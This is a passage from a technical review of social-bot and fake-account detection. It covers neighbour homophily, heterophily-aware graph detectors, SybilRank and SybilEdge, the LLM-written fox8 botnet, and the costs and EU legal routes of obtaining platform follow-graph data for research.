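| Bots in TwiBot-22, following | 6.3% | 3.8% | 1.6 |

In both datasets, and for both types of link, bots link to bots slightly more often than humans do, so knowing whom an account links to helps only a little in detecting bots. In TwiBot-22, one follower link to a bot raises the probability that an account is a bot from 14% to about 18%. In the repost graph, one link to a suspended account raises the probability that an account is suspended from 0.7% to about 7%.

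None of these figures describes Twitter as a whole. The ratio for hateful accounts is probably too high, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose accounts to label partly by how close they were, in the repost graph, to users of hateful terms. TwiBot-22's crawler favoured varied neighbours, so the dataset may be missing some links between similar accounts. The TwiBot-20 figures are based on the few links between labelled accounts. They also look odd, because both classes' following links lead mostly to bots. The accounts people follow should include celebrities, so the names of the two link types may have been swapped.

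Overall homophily scores for the same dataset can differ widely depending on the measure. Ye and colleagues report class-insensitive homophily of 0.98 for cresci-2015, 0.21 for MGTAB and 0.11 for TwiBot-20. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* reports edge homophily of 0.92 for MGTAB and 0.53 for TwiBot-20. If TwiBot-20's labelled accounts were linked at random, its edge homophily would be about 0.51, so by either measure its links join accounts of the same kind barely more often than chance.

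The averages also hide large differences between bots. Ye and colleagues sorted the bots in MGTAB into four groups by the share of their neighbours that were also bots. Many had few bot neighbours, and a GCN was less accurate on those than on bots whose neighbours were mostly bots.

### How human neighbours hide a bot

Averaging an account's suspicion score with those of its neighbours can bring a bot's score close to a human's. Suppose a bot scores 0.9 and has nine human neighbours who each score 0.1. The plain average is (0.9 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.18, while a person who scores 0.1 and has nine similar neighbours stays at 0.10.

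A cut-off at 0.14 would still separate those two, but it would not separate the bot from a person with eight human neighbours and one bot neighbour, who also gets (9 × 0.1 + 0.9)/10 = 0.18 after one layer. If each of the bot's neighbours has 99 links, nearly all to ordinary people, a second layer lowers the bot's value to about 0.115. The two layers together reduce the gap between the bot and an ordinary person from 0.8 to about 0.015. This is over-smoothing caused by human neighbours, and it takes far fewer layers than over-smoothing across a whole graph.

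Keeping each account's own value separate from its neighbours' mean avoids the problem in this example. The bot is then represented by (0.9, 0.1), the first person by (0.1, 0.1) and the second person by (0.1, 0.19). A classifier can rely on the first number when the second is uninformative.

Ye and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in cresci-2015. They added links between bots and humans until the homophily score fell from 0.98 to 0.38, then trained detectors on a tenth of the accounts. An MLP that didn't use the links was 88.2% accurate, while the GCN was 75.2% accurate. BotRGCN and the relational graph transformer, which both keep an account's own data partly separate from its neighbours' data, reached 96.6%. GraphSAGE also keeps them separate but scored 81.4%, so separation alone does not ensure high accuracy.

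Wu and colleagues removed the links between bots and humans from TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, a tenth at a time, and tested a GCN, a graph attention network, BotRGCN and the relational graph transformer after each removal. All four became steadily more accurate on both datasets, and they performed almost equally well once no mixed links remained. The researchers conclude that mixed links harm detection and that the four networks differ mainly in how well they handle such links.

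Nobody can clean a real network this way, because finding the mixed links requires every account's label, which the detector is supposed to predict. The test also reveals some of those labels. Once only same-label links remain, any test account linked to a known bot must be a bot, so accuracy would probably have risen even if the mixed links had done no harm. Removing every same-label link would reveal as much, since any account linked to a known bot would then have to be human.

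### Detectors that allow for mixed links

A practical detector has to estimate from the data which links join a bot to a human. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, or to reduce the errors these links cause when they can't be identified.

**Signed weights.** Ordinary attention gives each neighbour a positive weight, so it can only pull an account towards its neighbours. HOFA, the detector of Ye and colleagues, allows negative weights as well. For accounts u and v it computes

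α = tanh( g · [q_u, k_v] )

where q_u and k_v are learned transformations of the two accounts' rows, the brackets join them end to end, and g is a learned vector. The function tanh keeps α between −1 and 1. A positive weight makes the two accounts more alike and a negative one pushes them apart.

Measured from the midpoint of 0.5, the bot in the example above scores +0.4 and the people score −0.4. Adding the neighbours' mean to the bot's own score with a weight of +1 gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which no longer marks it as a bot. A weight of −1 gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A person among people, with a weight of +1, ends up at −0.8, so the gap between the bot and that person doubles from 0.8 to 1.6.

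HOFA learns the signs partly from an extra loss on links whose two accounts both have training labels:

max( 0, 1 − α·y )

where α is the link's average weight over the layers, and y is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. A mixed link with a weight of −0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss, and one with a weight of +0.5 adds 1.5. On new accounts the sign has to come from the features. If a bot's profile and description pass for a person's, its links to people will probably get positive weights, and the disguise will work as before.

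HOFA also adds links between similar accounts. It trains an MLP on the account features, compares the accounts' hidden representations, and joins each account to the most similar one by a new type of edge. These links are much more homophilous than the original ones. Joining each account to more than one other lowered both homophily and accuracy. Removing the added links lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on TwiBot-20 and 0.3 on MGTAB.

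**Contrastive training.** Wu and colleagues' detector, BotSCL, also has signed weights, one for each number in a neighbour's row, so it can add some of the neighbour's features and subtract others. Its larger change is in training, where it supplements the ordinary classification loss, which depends only on whether each account gets the right label, with a contrastive loss. This loss is lower when accounts of the same class have similar rows, whether or not they share a link.

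The researchers make two altered copies of the graph, by deleting random links and by swapping the features of training accounts within the same class. For account i in one copy, the loss is

Lᵢ = −(1/n) Σⱼ log( exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) )

Here z is an account's final row, j runs over the n accounts in the other copy with the same label as i, and k runs over all the sampled accounts in that copy. The constant τ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. Suppose the other copy contains one bot and one person, and account i is a bot. If its similarity is 0.9 to the bot and 0.7 to the person, the loss is 0.06. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.9. A logistic regression then assigns the labels, using each account's rows from before and after the graph layers.

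**Separate encoders.** BotHP, the detector in *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery*, processes each account with both an existing graph network and a small network that reads only the account's own features. An attention step weights the two results for each account, so the detector can rely less on the neighbours where their data is misleading.

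Both parts first train without labels. The graph network uses data from neighbours to fill in features that the researchers have hidden, while the other part reconstructs an account's features from a damaged copy. A further task clusters accounts with similar rows, which can bring together bots that have no links to one another.

Removing the graph network lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on TwiBot-20 and 4.3 on MGTAB, whereas removing the account-only part lowered it by 0.9 and 0.8. Neighbours were therefore the more valuable source, at least once the detector could keep the account's own data intact.

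Spectral filters treat a feature as a signal spread over the graph. A signal that changes little from an account to its neighbours has a low frequency, and one that changes sharply has a high frequency. The frequencies are the eigenvalues of the matrix L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which range from 0 to 2. Here A and D are the matrices from the GCN layer, but without self-loops.

For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for two linked accounts are the sum of a shared part (0.5, 0.5), with frequency 0, and a difference (0.4, −0.4), with frequency 2. A GCN layer keeps the shared part and removes the difference, so both accounts end up with a score of 0.5. If one is a bot and the other a person, the layer has removed the information that distinguishes them.

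Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HW-GNN*, train five filters, each of which concentrates on one band of frequencies through a bell-shaped window:

G(λ) = exp( −(λ − ω)² / (2σ²) )

where λ is the frequency, ω the centre of the band and σ its width. The training penalises centres that stray far from a target of 2(1 − h), where h is the edge homophily. An edge homophily of 0.92 gives a target of 0.16, so the filters mostly smooth, while 0.53 gives 0.94 and lets more of the differences through. Computing the frequencies exactly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of accounts, so the researchers approximate each filter with a few repeated multiplications by L.

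A sample of labelled links is enough to estimate h, so it is much easier to obtain than the kind of every individual link.

All four detectors beat the older graph networks that their developers reran. For each study, the table gives the accuracy of the better of BotRGCN and the relational graph transformer, and then the accuracy of the new detector.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
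| HOFA | 77.9% → 82.3% | – | 87.5% → 88.7% |
| BotSCL | 86.6% → 87.3% | 79.7% → 82.4% | – |
| BotHP | 86.5% → 87.7% | – | 89.8% → 91.5% |
| HW-GNN | 86.7% → 90.4% | 78.6% → 80.7% | 89.8% → 92.8% |

HOFA reports lower scores because it used a tenth of the labelled accounts for training and left out the unlabelled support accounts. Leaving out the support accounts removes nearly all the links in TwiBot-20, which may be why even the plain MLP, at 78.6%, beat both older graph networks.

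HW-GNN's 90.4% on TwiBot-20 beats the 89.9% from the vote of five fine-tuned ChatGPT classifiers by about six test accounts. Liu and colleagues report their largest gains on T-Social, a network of 5.8 million accounts from a paper on anomaly detection. Some of their figures need checking. For the model without the windows, they list an accuracy of 79.6% and an F1 of 88.4 on MGTAB. MGTAB is 27% bots, so an F1 that high for the bot class would require an accuracy of at least 93%, and an average F1 over both classes can't exceed the accuracy.

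These gains come from whole designs, which also differ in their encoders and training. The ablations isolate the part of each detector that deals with mixed links. This is the accuracy each one lost without that part:

| Detector | What the researchers changed | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotSCL | positive weights only | 0.4 | 0.3 | – |
| HOFA | ordinary attention in place of signed weights | 1.0 | – | 1.5 |
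| BotHP | no account-only encoder | 0.9 | – | 0.8 |
| HW-GNN | no guidance from homophily | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The drops are between 0.3 and 1.6 points. On TwiBot-22, BotSCL's signed weights mattered more for F1, which fell from 61.5 to 53.4 without them. Its training loss made a larger difference to accuracy, which fell by 2.8 points on TwiBot-20 and 2.3 on TwiBot-22 with an ordinary classification loss. That left BotSCL below the relational graph transformer on TwiBot-20 and only slightly above BotRGCN on TwiBot-22.

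## Which signals are costly for an operator to fake

On the bot benchmarks, accounts link to others of their own kind, bot or human, only slightly more often than chance. Links could still be a defender's best evidence if operators find them hard to obtain. The relevant cost is the cost per account, because an operator with a thousand accounts must pay a thousand times for anything software can't do.

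| Signal | Who determines it | Cost to an operator with many accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | the operator | close to nothing, with a language model |
| Name, photo and description | the operator | close to nothing |
| Creation date | the platform, at registration | years of waiting, or the price of an old account |
| Accounts it follows | the operator | close to nothing |
| Followers | other accounts | low if the operator owns or buys them, high if they are real people |
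| Accepted friend requests | the people who received them | high, because many strangers refuse |

An account's creation date is a limited safeguard because operators can buy compromised accounts, which come with their original creation date and their real owner's friends and posting history. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) cites a report that 1.5 million fake or compromised Facebook accounts were on sale in February 2010.

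Most of the evidence on how hard links are to fake comes from research on fake accounts, whether people or software run them. This research began more than a decade before anyone used graph convolution to detect bots.

### Random walks from trusted accounts

A Sybil is one of many fake identities that a single party runs. With enough of them, that party can outvote the honest members of a system. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposes a defence based on the social network. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but a link to a real person requires that person's consent. If few people give it, only a few links connect the fake accounts to real users.

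*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) describes a procedure in which each account starts a random route that passes from friend to friend for roughly √n · log n steps, where n is the number of accounts. The accounts along the route register the account that started it and can later act as its witnesses. To check a suspect, a verifier compares the suspect's witnesses with the accounts on its own route, and accepts the suspect if the accounts where the two routes cross confirm that they registered it. Two long routes that start among real people will probably cross, but a route that starts among fakes must first pass through one of the few links to real accounts.

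For a million accounts, √n · log n is about 14,000 steps. Cao and colleagues' system, SybilRank, needs only about log n steps because it computes where random walks would end up instead of tracing them individually. Staff first check a few accounts by hand, and the program gives these accounts a stock of "trust". At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

T′(v) = Σᵤ T(u) / d(u)

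Here u runs over the friends of v, and d(u) is the number of friends u has. After the last step, the program divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, with the suspects at the bottom.

Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five real accounts, r1 to r5, and four fakes, f1 to f4. The real accounts' friendships are r1–r2, r1–r5, r2–r3, r2–r4, r3–r4 and r3–r5, and the fakes' are f1–f2, f1–f3, f2–f3, f2–f4 and f3–f4. One friendship, r5–f1, connects the two groups. The program treats r1 and r2 as trusted and gives each 324 units. In the first step, r1 passes 162 units to each of its two friends, and r2 passes 108 to each of its three.

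| Account | Friends | Trust at start | After four steps | Per friend after four steps | Per friend in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 | 324 | 93 | 46.5 | 27 |
| r2 | 3 | 324 | 131 | 43.7 | 27 |
| r3 | 3 | 0 | 144 | 48.0 | 27 |
| r4 | 2 | 0 | 92 | 46.0 | 27 |
| r5 | 3 | 0 | 90 | 30.0 | 27 |
| f1 | 3 | 0 | 54 | 18.0 | 27 |
| f2, f3 | 3 each | 0 | 16 each | 5.3 | 27 |
| f4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 | 27 |

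After four steps, the fakes hold 98 of the 648 units of trust, and every fake ranks below every real account. With more steps, trust would keep flowing across the r5–f1 link until every account had 27 units per friend and the ranking disappeared. SybilRank avoids this by stopping early. Over-smoothing in a GCN works the same way.

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many fake accounts can outrank real ones in a well-connected network where the fakes' links to real users are placed at random. That number grows at most in proportion to the number of those links times log n, where n is the number of accounts in the network, so the guarantee is useful only if such links are scarce.

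### Fakes without a community

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard with three later schemes and found that all four rank accounts by how well connected they are to a trusted account. On an artificial network of two communities with 256 accounts each, the four rankings agreed closely only in giving the first 256 places to the trusted account's own community. The order within each community differed between schemes.

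The schemes therefore amount to community detection, which off-the-shelf programs can also do. As a result, the schemes rank a real person in the other community no better than a fake. Viswanath and colleagues conclude that networks with strong communities are especially vulnerable. Two years later, SybilRank addressed this by placing trusted accounts in every major community, which took about 100 manual inspections on a network of 11 million accounts.

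*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fake accounts that had been banned by Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. About 80% of them had no friendship with any other fake. The rest formed about 7,000 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members, but most of these connected fakes were in a single group of 63,541. Its members had 134,941 friendships with one another and 9.8 million with real users, or about 155 each. A detection method that guaranteed to accept no more than one fake per link to a real user could therefore still accept the whole group.

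The friendships between fake accounts on Renren were mostly accidental. Operators used software that looked for popular users to befriend, and successful fakes are popular, so the fakes sometimes befriended each other. Most of these friendships formed at random points in an account's life, whereas an operator who wanted a cluster would probably have created them first. The fakes also had about as many friends as social-network users usually have, although *SocialWatch* (Huang, Xie and colleagues) lists the number of links among the features that are hard to mimic.

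Even so, SybilRank did well at Tuenti, Spain's largest social network. Tuenti employed 14 people full time to inspect suspicious accounts, and only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. That precision is high, but it doesn't measure how many fakes with plenty of real friends ranked higher and went undetected. The Tuenti and Renren results are compatible if operators run both low-effort fakes with few friends and better ones with many.

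*Integro*, a later system, first predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, then lowers the weight of their links before the random walk. Boshmaf (2016) reports that *Integro*'s precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been 10% or less somewhere in that comparison, far below its 90% in 2012. The newer test may have covered a harder part of the ranking, or the fakes may have gained more real friends in the meantime.

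### Links that the other side has to accept

Anyone can follow a public account on Twitter with one click, without the owner's agreement. A friendship on Renren or Facebook requires the recipient to accept a request, so someone who may know whether they have met the sender judges each one.

On Renren, people accepted 79% of friend requests from real users and 26% of those from fake accounts. Fake accounts also sent requests much faster. The clustering coefficient, which measures how many of an account's friends are friends with each other, averaged 0.0386 for real users and 0.0006 for fakes. To match real users on that measure, a fake account would have to get whole groups of acquaintances to accept its requests.

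Simple cut-offs on these three signals caught 98.7% of the fakes in a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones. On a network of 120 million people, that error rate would mean wrongly flagging 600,000. The version that Renren deployed adjusted its cut-offs continuously and led to about 100,000 bans in six months.

An accepted friend request is weak evidence if the recipient accepts everyone. Cao and Yang (2013), in *SybilFence*, warned that fakes could escape the older defences by collecting many links to real users, and proposed adding negative feedback from users. By 2020, an account's overall rejection rate was a poor indicator of whether it was fake on Facebook, where many fakes rarely or never had a request rejected. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, got more information from the same data by considering which users had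 accepted and which had refused.

Their algorithm, SybilEdge, estimates four rates for each established user j. Two are the chances that a fake account and a real account would pick j for a request. The other two are the chances that j would accept a request from a fake and from a real account. For a new account, it then multiplies the odds of being fake by two ratios per request:

odds = π/(1 − π) · ∏ⱼ [ rⱼ(fake) / rⱼ(real) ] · [ xⱼ(fake) / xⱼ(real) ]

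Here π is the share of new accounts that are fake, rⱼ is the chance of picking j, and xⱼ is the chance that j would respond as j did.

Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a newcomer sends three requests.

- Ana receives requests from fakes 1.5 times as often as from real accounts, relative to how many requests each group sends. She accepts 30% of fakes and 60% of real people.
- Ben receives both equally and accepts everyone.
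- Chloe receives requests from fakes twice as often, and accepts 20% of fakes and 80% of real people.

If Ana and Chloe refuse, the odds that the account is fake are 1/19 × (1.5 × 0.7/0.4) × 1 × (2 × 0.8/0.2) = 21/19, a probability of 52%. If they both accept, the probability is 2%. Ben's acceptance doesn't change either probability. A GCN layer, by contrast, would average Ben's features with everyone else's, so a link to him would make a fake account look more human.

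Many users have received only a few requests from known fakes, so SybilEdge pulls each estimate towards the user's overall acceptance rate:

estimate = (accepted + φ · overall rate) / (received + φ)

If Dan accepts 60% of all requests but has refused the only two from known fakes, the raw estimate of his acceptance rate for fakes is 0%. With φ = 10, the estimate becomes (0 + 10 × 0.6)/(2 + 10) = 50%, and his responses have little weight until there is more data.

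Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of friend requests across Facebook and tested it on accounts no more than a week old. Its AUC was 0.91 for accounts that had sent more than 15 requests. In a test on one country with about a million users, the best of the older graph methods, which included SybilRank, had an AUC of at most 0.77. The best method did no better than guessing on accounts with more than 45 requests, because the fakes that had sent the most requests had befriended many people who accept anyone.

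Recipients' responses to friend requests alone gave an AUC of 0.80, and the rest of SybilEdge's performance came from the choice of recipients. Operators control that choice, so part of SybilEdge's advantage depends on a signal they could change. Giving more weight to the responses makes the algorithm harder to manipulate, but it then misses more fakes. The labels for both training and testing came from Facebook's own classifiers, so the AUC measures how well SybilEdge predicts the labels that those classifiers assign later.

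*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system that computes features of an account from its direct and indirect neighbours, such as the average number of friends that its friends have. An operator can rewrite a profile in seconds but has little influence over the friends of friends. A neural network learns first from a large set of rough automatic labels, then from a small set of careful human ones. The method is similar to a GCN, but it uses fixed summaries of the neighbours instead of learned averaging.

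According to VentureBeat (2019), Facebook credited the system with reducing abusive accounts by 20%, or hundreds of millions of accounts, over its first two years. Simpler models handle sign-ups, and the system is used for the difficult cases that remain. Xu and colleagues report that Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, and estimate that 5% of monthly active users were abusive accounts, about the same share as in 2019. The extra detection may therefore have done little more than keep pace with new fakes.

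### The fox8 botnet

Language models made text easier to fake. Yang and Menczer (2023) documented an early case on Twitter in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it declined a request, and found it in posts by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, about three-quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news. In all, 1,140 accounts had linked to at least one of the three.

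The accounts had descriptions, stolen selfies and a natural mix of posts, replies and reposts. Most were over seven years old, so a detector that used age as evidence of a real person would have classified them as genuine. Botometer flagged almost none of them.

The botnet's follow links looked engineered. Each bot had about 14 followers within the botnet and followed about 13 other members, with little variation between bots, whereas real follower counts are extremely uneven. The bots also replied to one another about 12 times as often as did a comparison group of accounts that had posted about AI.

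A classifier that averaged over neighbours might have missed these bots, because only about one in eight of their links led to another member of the group. On average, each bot had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts. The group stood out because a particular set of 1,140 accounts would not normally follow each other at all, let alone so evenly. Searches for coordinated groups are designed to detect this kind of pattern.

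Text classifiers did badly at detecting the bots. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave nearly all the bots' posts a probability close to zero of being AI-generated. Yang and Menczer averaged the scores from OpenAI's detector over each account's posts and chose the best cut-off, which separated the bots from older human accounts with an F1 of 0.84. With the same cut-off, the detector labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts as bots. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short posts such as "thank you" had raised many of the scores.

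Despite these failures, several recent detectors reach 96% to 99% accuracy on Fox8-23, the dataset built from this botnet, but the dataset is easier than real-world detection. Half its accounts are bots, many of which discuss cryptocurrency. Its human accounts come from four older collections, with posts from years before ChatGPT. A model can therefore separate the two groups by topic and date without learning much about language models.

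Yang and Menczer found the botnet only because its operator had published ChatGPT's refusals. They expect other operators to be less careless.

### A simulated botnet

Field cases are rare, so researchers also simulate them. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) built an environment in which agents powered by language models post and comment on their own initiative. They used it to produce BotSim-24, a dataset that mixes these agents with real human accounts. They disguised the bots' profiles, text and interactions to counter known detection methods, and found that detectors that had worked on older datasets did worse on this one.

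That seems to conflict with the 99.2% that BotRGCN and the relational graph transformer scored on BotSim-24 in Lu and colleagues' tests, though different features and data preparation might explain the gap. Either way, the score is not evidence that neighbourhood data helps detection, because the edges in those tests came from the accounts' own features.

A simulation also can't show how hard it is for a bot to seem interesting enough for real people to follow or familiar enough for them to befriend, because software decides which simulated accounts interact. BotSim-24 can be used to test how well a detector handles disguised text and profiles, but measuring that difficulty requires data from a live network.

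### Evidence from real campaigns since 2025

Some researchers expect campaigns to go beyond single bots that write well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. It also predicts that such agents will map social networks and win followers in vulnerable communities with tailored appeals. If that happened, followers and accepted requests would also become easier for operators to get.

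Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credibility, and language models supply volume, translation and variety. By their definition, fox8 was not a swarm, because one operator ran it by preset rules and used ChatGPT only to write.

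The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a swarm that worked as described would be hard to recognise. But the existing field evidence points mainly to cheaper content. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wack and colleagues of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no measurable loss of credibility among readers. They also cite experiments by Olejnik in which small open models on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing political posts in a given persona's voice. Nobody has tested those models in a real coordinated campaign. Grimme's finding that AI-written content grew in posts about the 2024 US election fits the same pattern. None of these studies measured whether AI had made it cheaper to gain real followers or friends.

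### How the three views fare

Text that is easy to fake strengthens the case for using an account's neighbours to judge it, but only for some kinds of link. A follow graph mixes links an operator can create at will, such as the accounts a bot follows, with links that depend on other people's decisions. An R-GCN with separate weights for followers and followed accounts can learn to rely more on the followers, but it can't tell a selective follower from one who follows everyone back unless their features differ. SybilEdge makes that distinction using each person's history of responses to friend requests, which the public bot datasets don't record.

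Posts have lost the most value for those who judge an account by its own record. A profile's age and follower count are still harder to fake than its description, although fox8 shows that operators can obtain old accounts. The platform itself can see more of an account's record, including how fast it sends friend requests and what share of them people accept, which were among the strongest signals on Renren.

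Varying the wording of posts removes the simplest clue to coordination. Other clues are harder to remove because they come from the campaign's purpose. The fox8 accounts existed largely to promote a few websites, so they had to link to them even when their posts varied. The mixed operations that Schroeder and colleagues expect first would also include real influencers with real followers. Because these influencers' connections are genuine, neither their neighbours nor their own records would make them look fake, and only their part in a common plan could reveal them.

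## Who can obtain neighbourhood data

A platform can look up any account's followers in its own database. Everyone else has to request them through a data interface, and X, formerly Twitter, charges for each one.

### What one neighbourhood costs

X charges for every item its interface returns. In July 2026 it charged 1 cent for each profile, follower or followed account, and half a cent for each post. Xpoz (2026), a data vendor, found the prices unchanged on 4 October. According to older X documentation, one request returns up to 1,000 followers with their profiles.

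Suppose a researcher wants to classify an account that has 300 followers and follows 200 others, and each of those 500 neighbours has 500 further links of its own. BotRGCN uses the profile and latest 200 posts of every account in its graph, so the data for a two-layer network would cost this much:

| Data collected | Accounts | Requests for lists of links | Profiles | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
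| The account itself | 1 | 0 | $0.01 | $1 |
| Its direct neighbours | 500 | 2 | $5 | $500 |
| Their neighbours | 250,000 | 1,000 | $2,500 | $250,000 |

The real bill would be lower, because accounts share neighbours and X charges only once a day for the same item. But X also limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, so collecting the 50 million in the last row would take almost 17 months or require a separate contract for large customers.

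Collecting the follower list of one famous neighbour can cost more than collecting those of all the others together. A list of ten million followers costs $100,000 and takes 10,000 requests. Those requests would have taken a week under X's older limit of 15 every 15 minutes. TweetScout's *X (Twitter) API Rate Limits in 2026* gives the current limit as 300 in the same period, which shortens the job to a little over eight hours and makes money a tighter limit than time.

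Researchers therefore collect a sample of neighbours. At X's current prices, collecting the profiles and posts of the 20 new accounts in the test by Cai and colleagues would cost about $20, and collecting those of the 552 neighbours would add about $558.

Nearly all of that is for posts, which seem to be the least useful part. Cai and colleagues trained a language model on each account's own text and profile fields. Its accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell by 2.8 points without the posts and by 14.3 points without the profile fields. If the same is true of neighbours, a researcher with a small budget would do better to buy their profiles and skip their posts.

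### After free access ended

Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, according to Boutopoulou (2026) in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. X then sold two flat-rate plans, at $200 and $5,000 a month. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, reports that X replaced them with pay-per-use pricing in April 2026. The new terms list hobbyists and prototype developers among the intended users, but not academic researchers.

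Detectors that use only an account's own record lost their free data too. The random forest of Yang and colleagues could use 8.6 million profiles a day at no charge, and the same number would now cost $86,000. Botometer needed 200 posts per account, which would now cost a dollar. Its developers stopped scoring accounts live in 2023. They kept the service online with stored scores calculated from data collected before June of that year, so it can't assess accounts created since then.

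Copies of TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 still exist, and researchers have tested several detectors from 2026 on them. A university could afford new profiles for all 229,580 accounts in TwiBot-20, which would cost about $2,300, and the latest 200 posts of its labelled accounts, which would cost at most $11,826. For TwiBot-22, new profiles would cost $10,000, and replacing its roughly 88 million posts would cost $440,000 and take 29 months under the monthly limit.

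Repeating the TwiBot-22 crawl would cost even more. The crawler retrieved up to 2,000 neighbours for every six accounts it kept. At today's prices, that would cost up to $20 for every six accounts, or about $3.3 million for a million accounts.

An update also can't recover accounts that X has since suspended, which probably include many of the bots. The labels date from 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so an account that has changed hands since then would have new data but an old label.

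### Access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes under Article 40. Under Article 40(12), a researcher applies directly to the platform for publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator vets the researcher and then requests the platform's internal data. Applicants for internal data must, among other things, belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data.

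Article 40(12) presumably covers follow lists that a platform displays. SybilEdge uses records of who refused a friend request, which are internal, so an outsider would need the more demanding route to get them.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the transparency rules of the Digital Services Act. This was the first non-compliance decision under the act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Of the fine, €40 million was for failures on research data.

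Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, analysed the reasoning in a leaked version of the decision to fine X. For five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no process for assessing applications for data access and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked on the requests, all part-time. It offered successful applicants roughly what any customer could buy for $5,000 a month.

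The Commission decided that charging researchers for public data, without a dedicated alternative, unlawfully restricts research. It also decided that researchers requesting public data need not belong to an institution or live in the EU, and that X may not use its terms of service to forbid them from scraping (automatically collecting data from the pages users see). According to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026), the Commission released the full decision in May.

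X has challenged the decision in court, arguing among other things that the Commission reads Article 40(12) too broadly and imposes duties that are not in the text (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026).

X has also promised to comply. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 16 July, describes free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions on applications and an end to the contractual ban on scraping. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

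If X keeps its promises, eligible researchers will no longer pay the prices above, but they may still be unable to collect whole neighbourhoods. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much that is. A quota that is generous for a study of a few thousand posts could run out while a researcher is collecting the accounts two steps away from a single user.

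Bekavac and Palmieri base their doubts on an audit of the research interfaces of Instagram and TikTok. They set up test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the platforms showed those accounts, and then tried to retrieve the same posts through the research interfaces. Instagram's interface leaves out accounts below a certain number of followers, which excluded 49% of the posts shown to the test accounts. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules.

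A follower threshold and late collection would both damage a graph used for bot detection. The threshold would remove new and obscure accounts, including many bots and many of the ordinary people a real user knows. Late collection would leave out the bots that the platform had already caught, so those remaining would mostly be ones it had failed to detect.

Scraping could fill some of these gaps, and Bekavac and Palmieri's audit depended on it. But X has agreed only to stop forbidding scraping by contract, and could still block it by technical means.

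By 16 September, regulators had not approved any requests for internal data under Article 40(4), which had been fully in force for almost a year. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) records this in notes on a talk given that day by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Researchers in Britain can apply to the platforms under Article 40(12) if their work concerns risks in the EU, but a British expert taskforce found that they still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

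### Networks with an open follow graph

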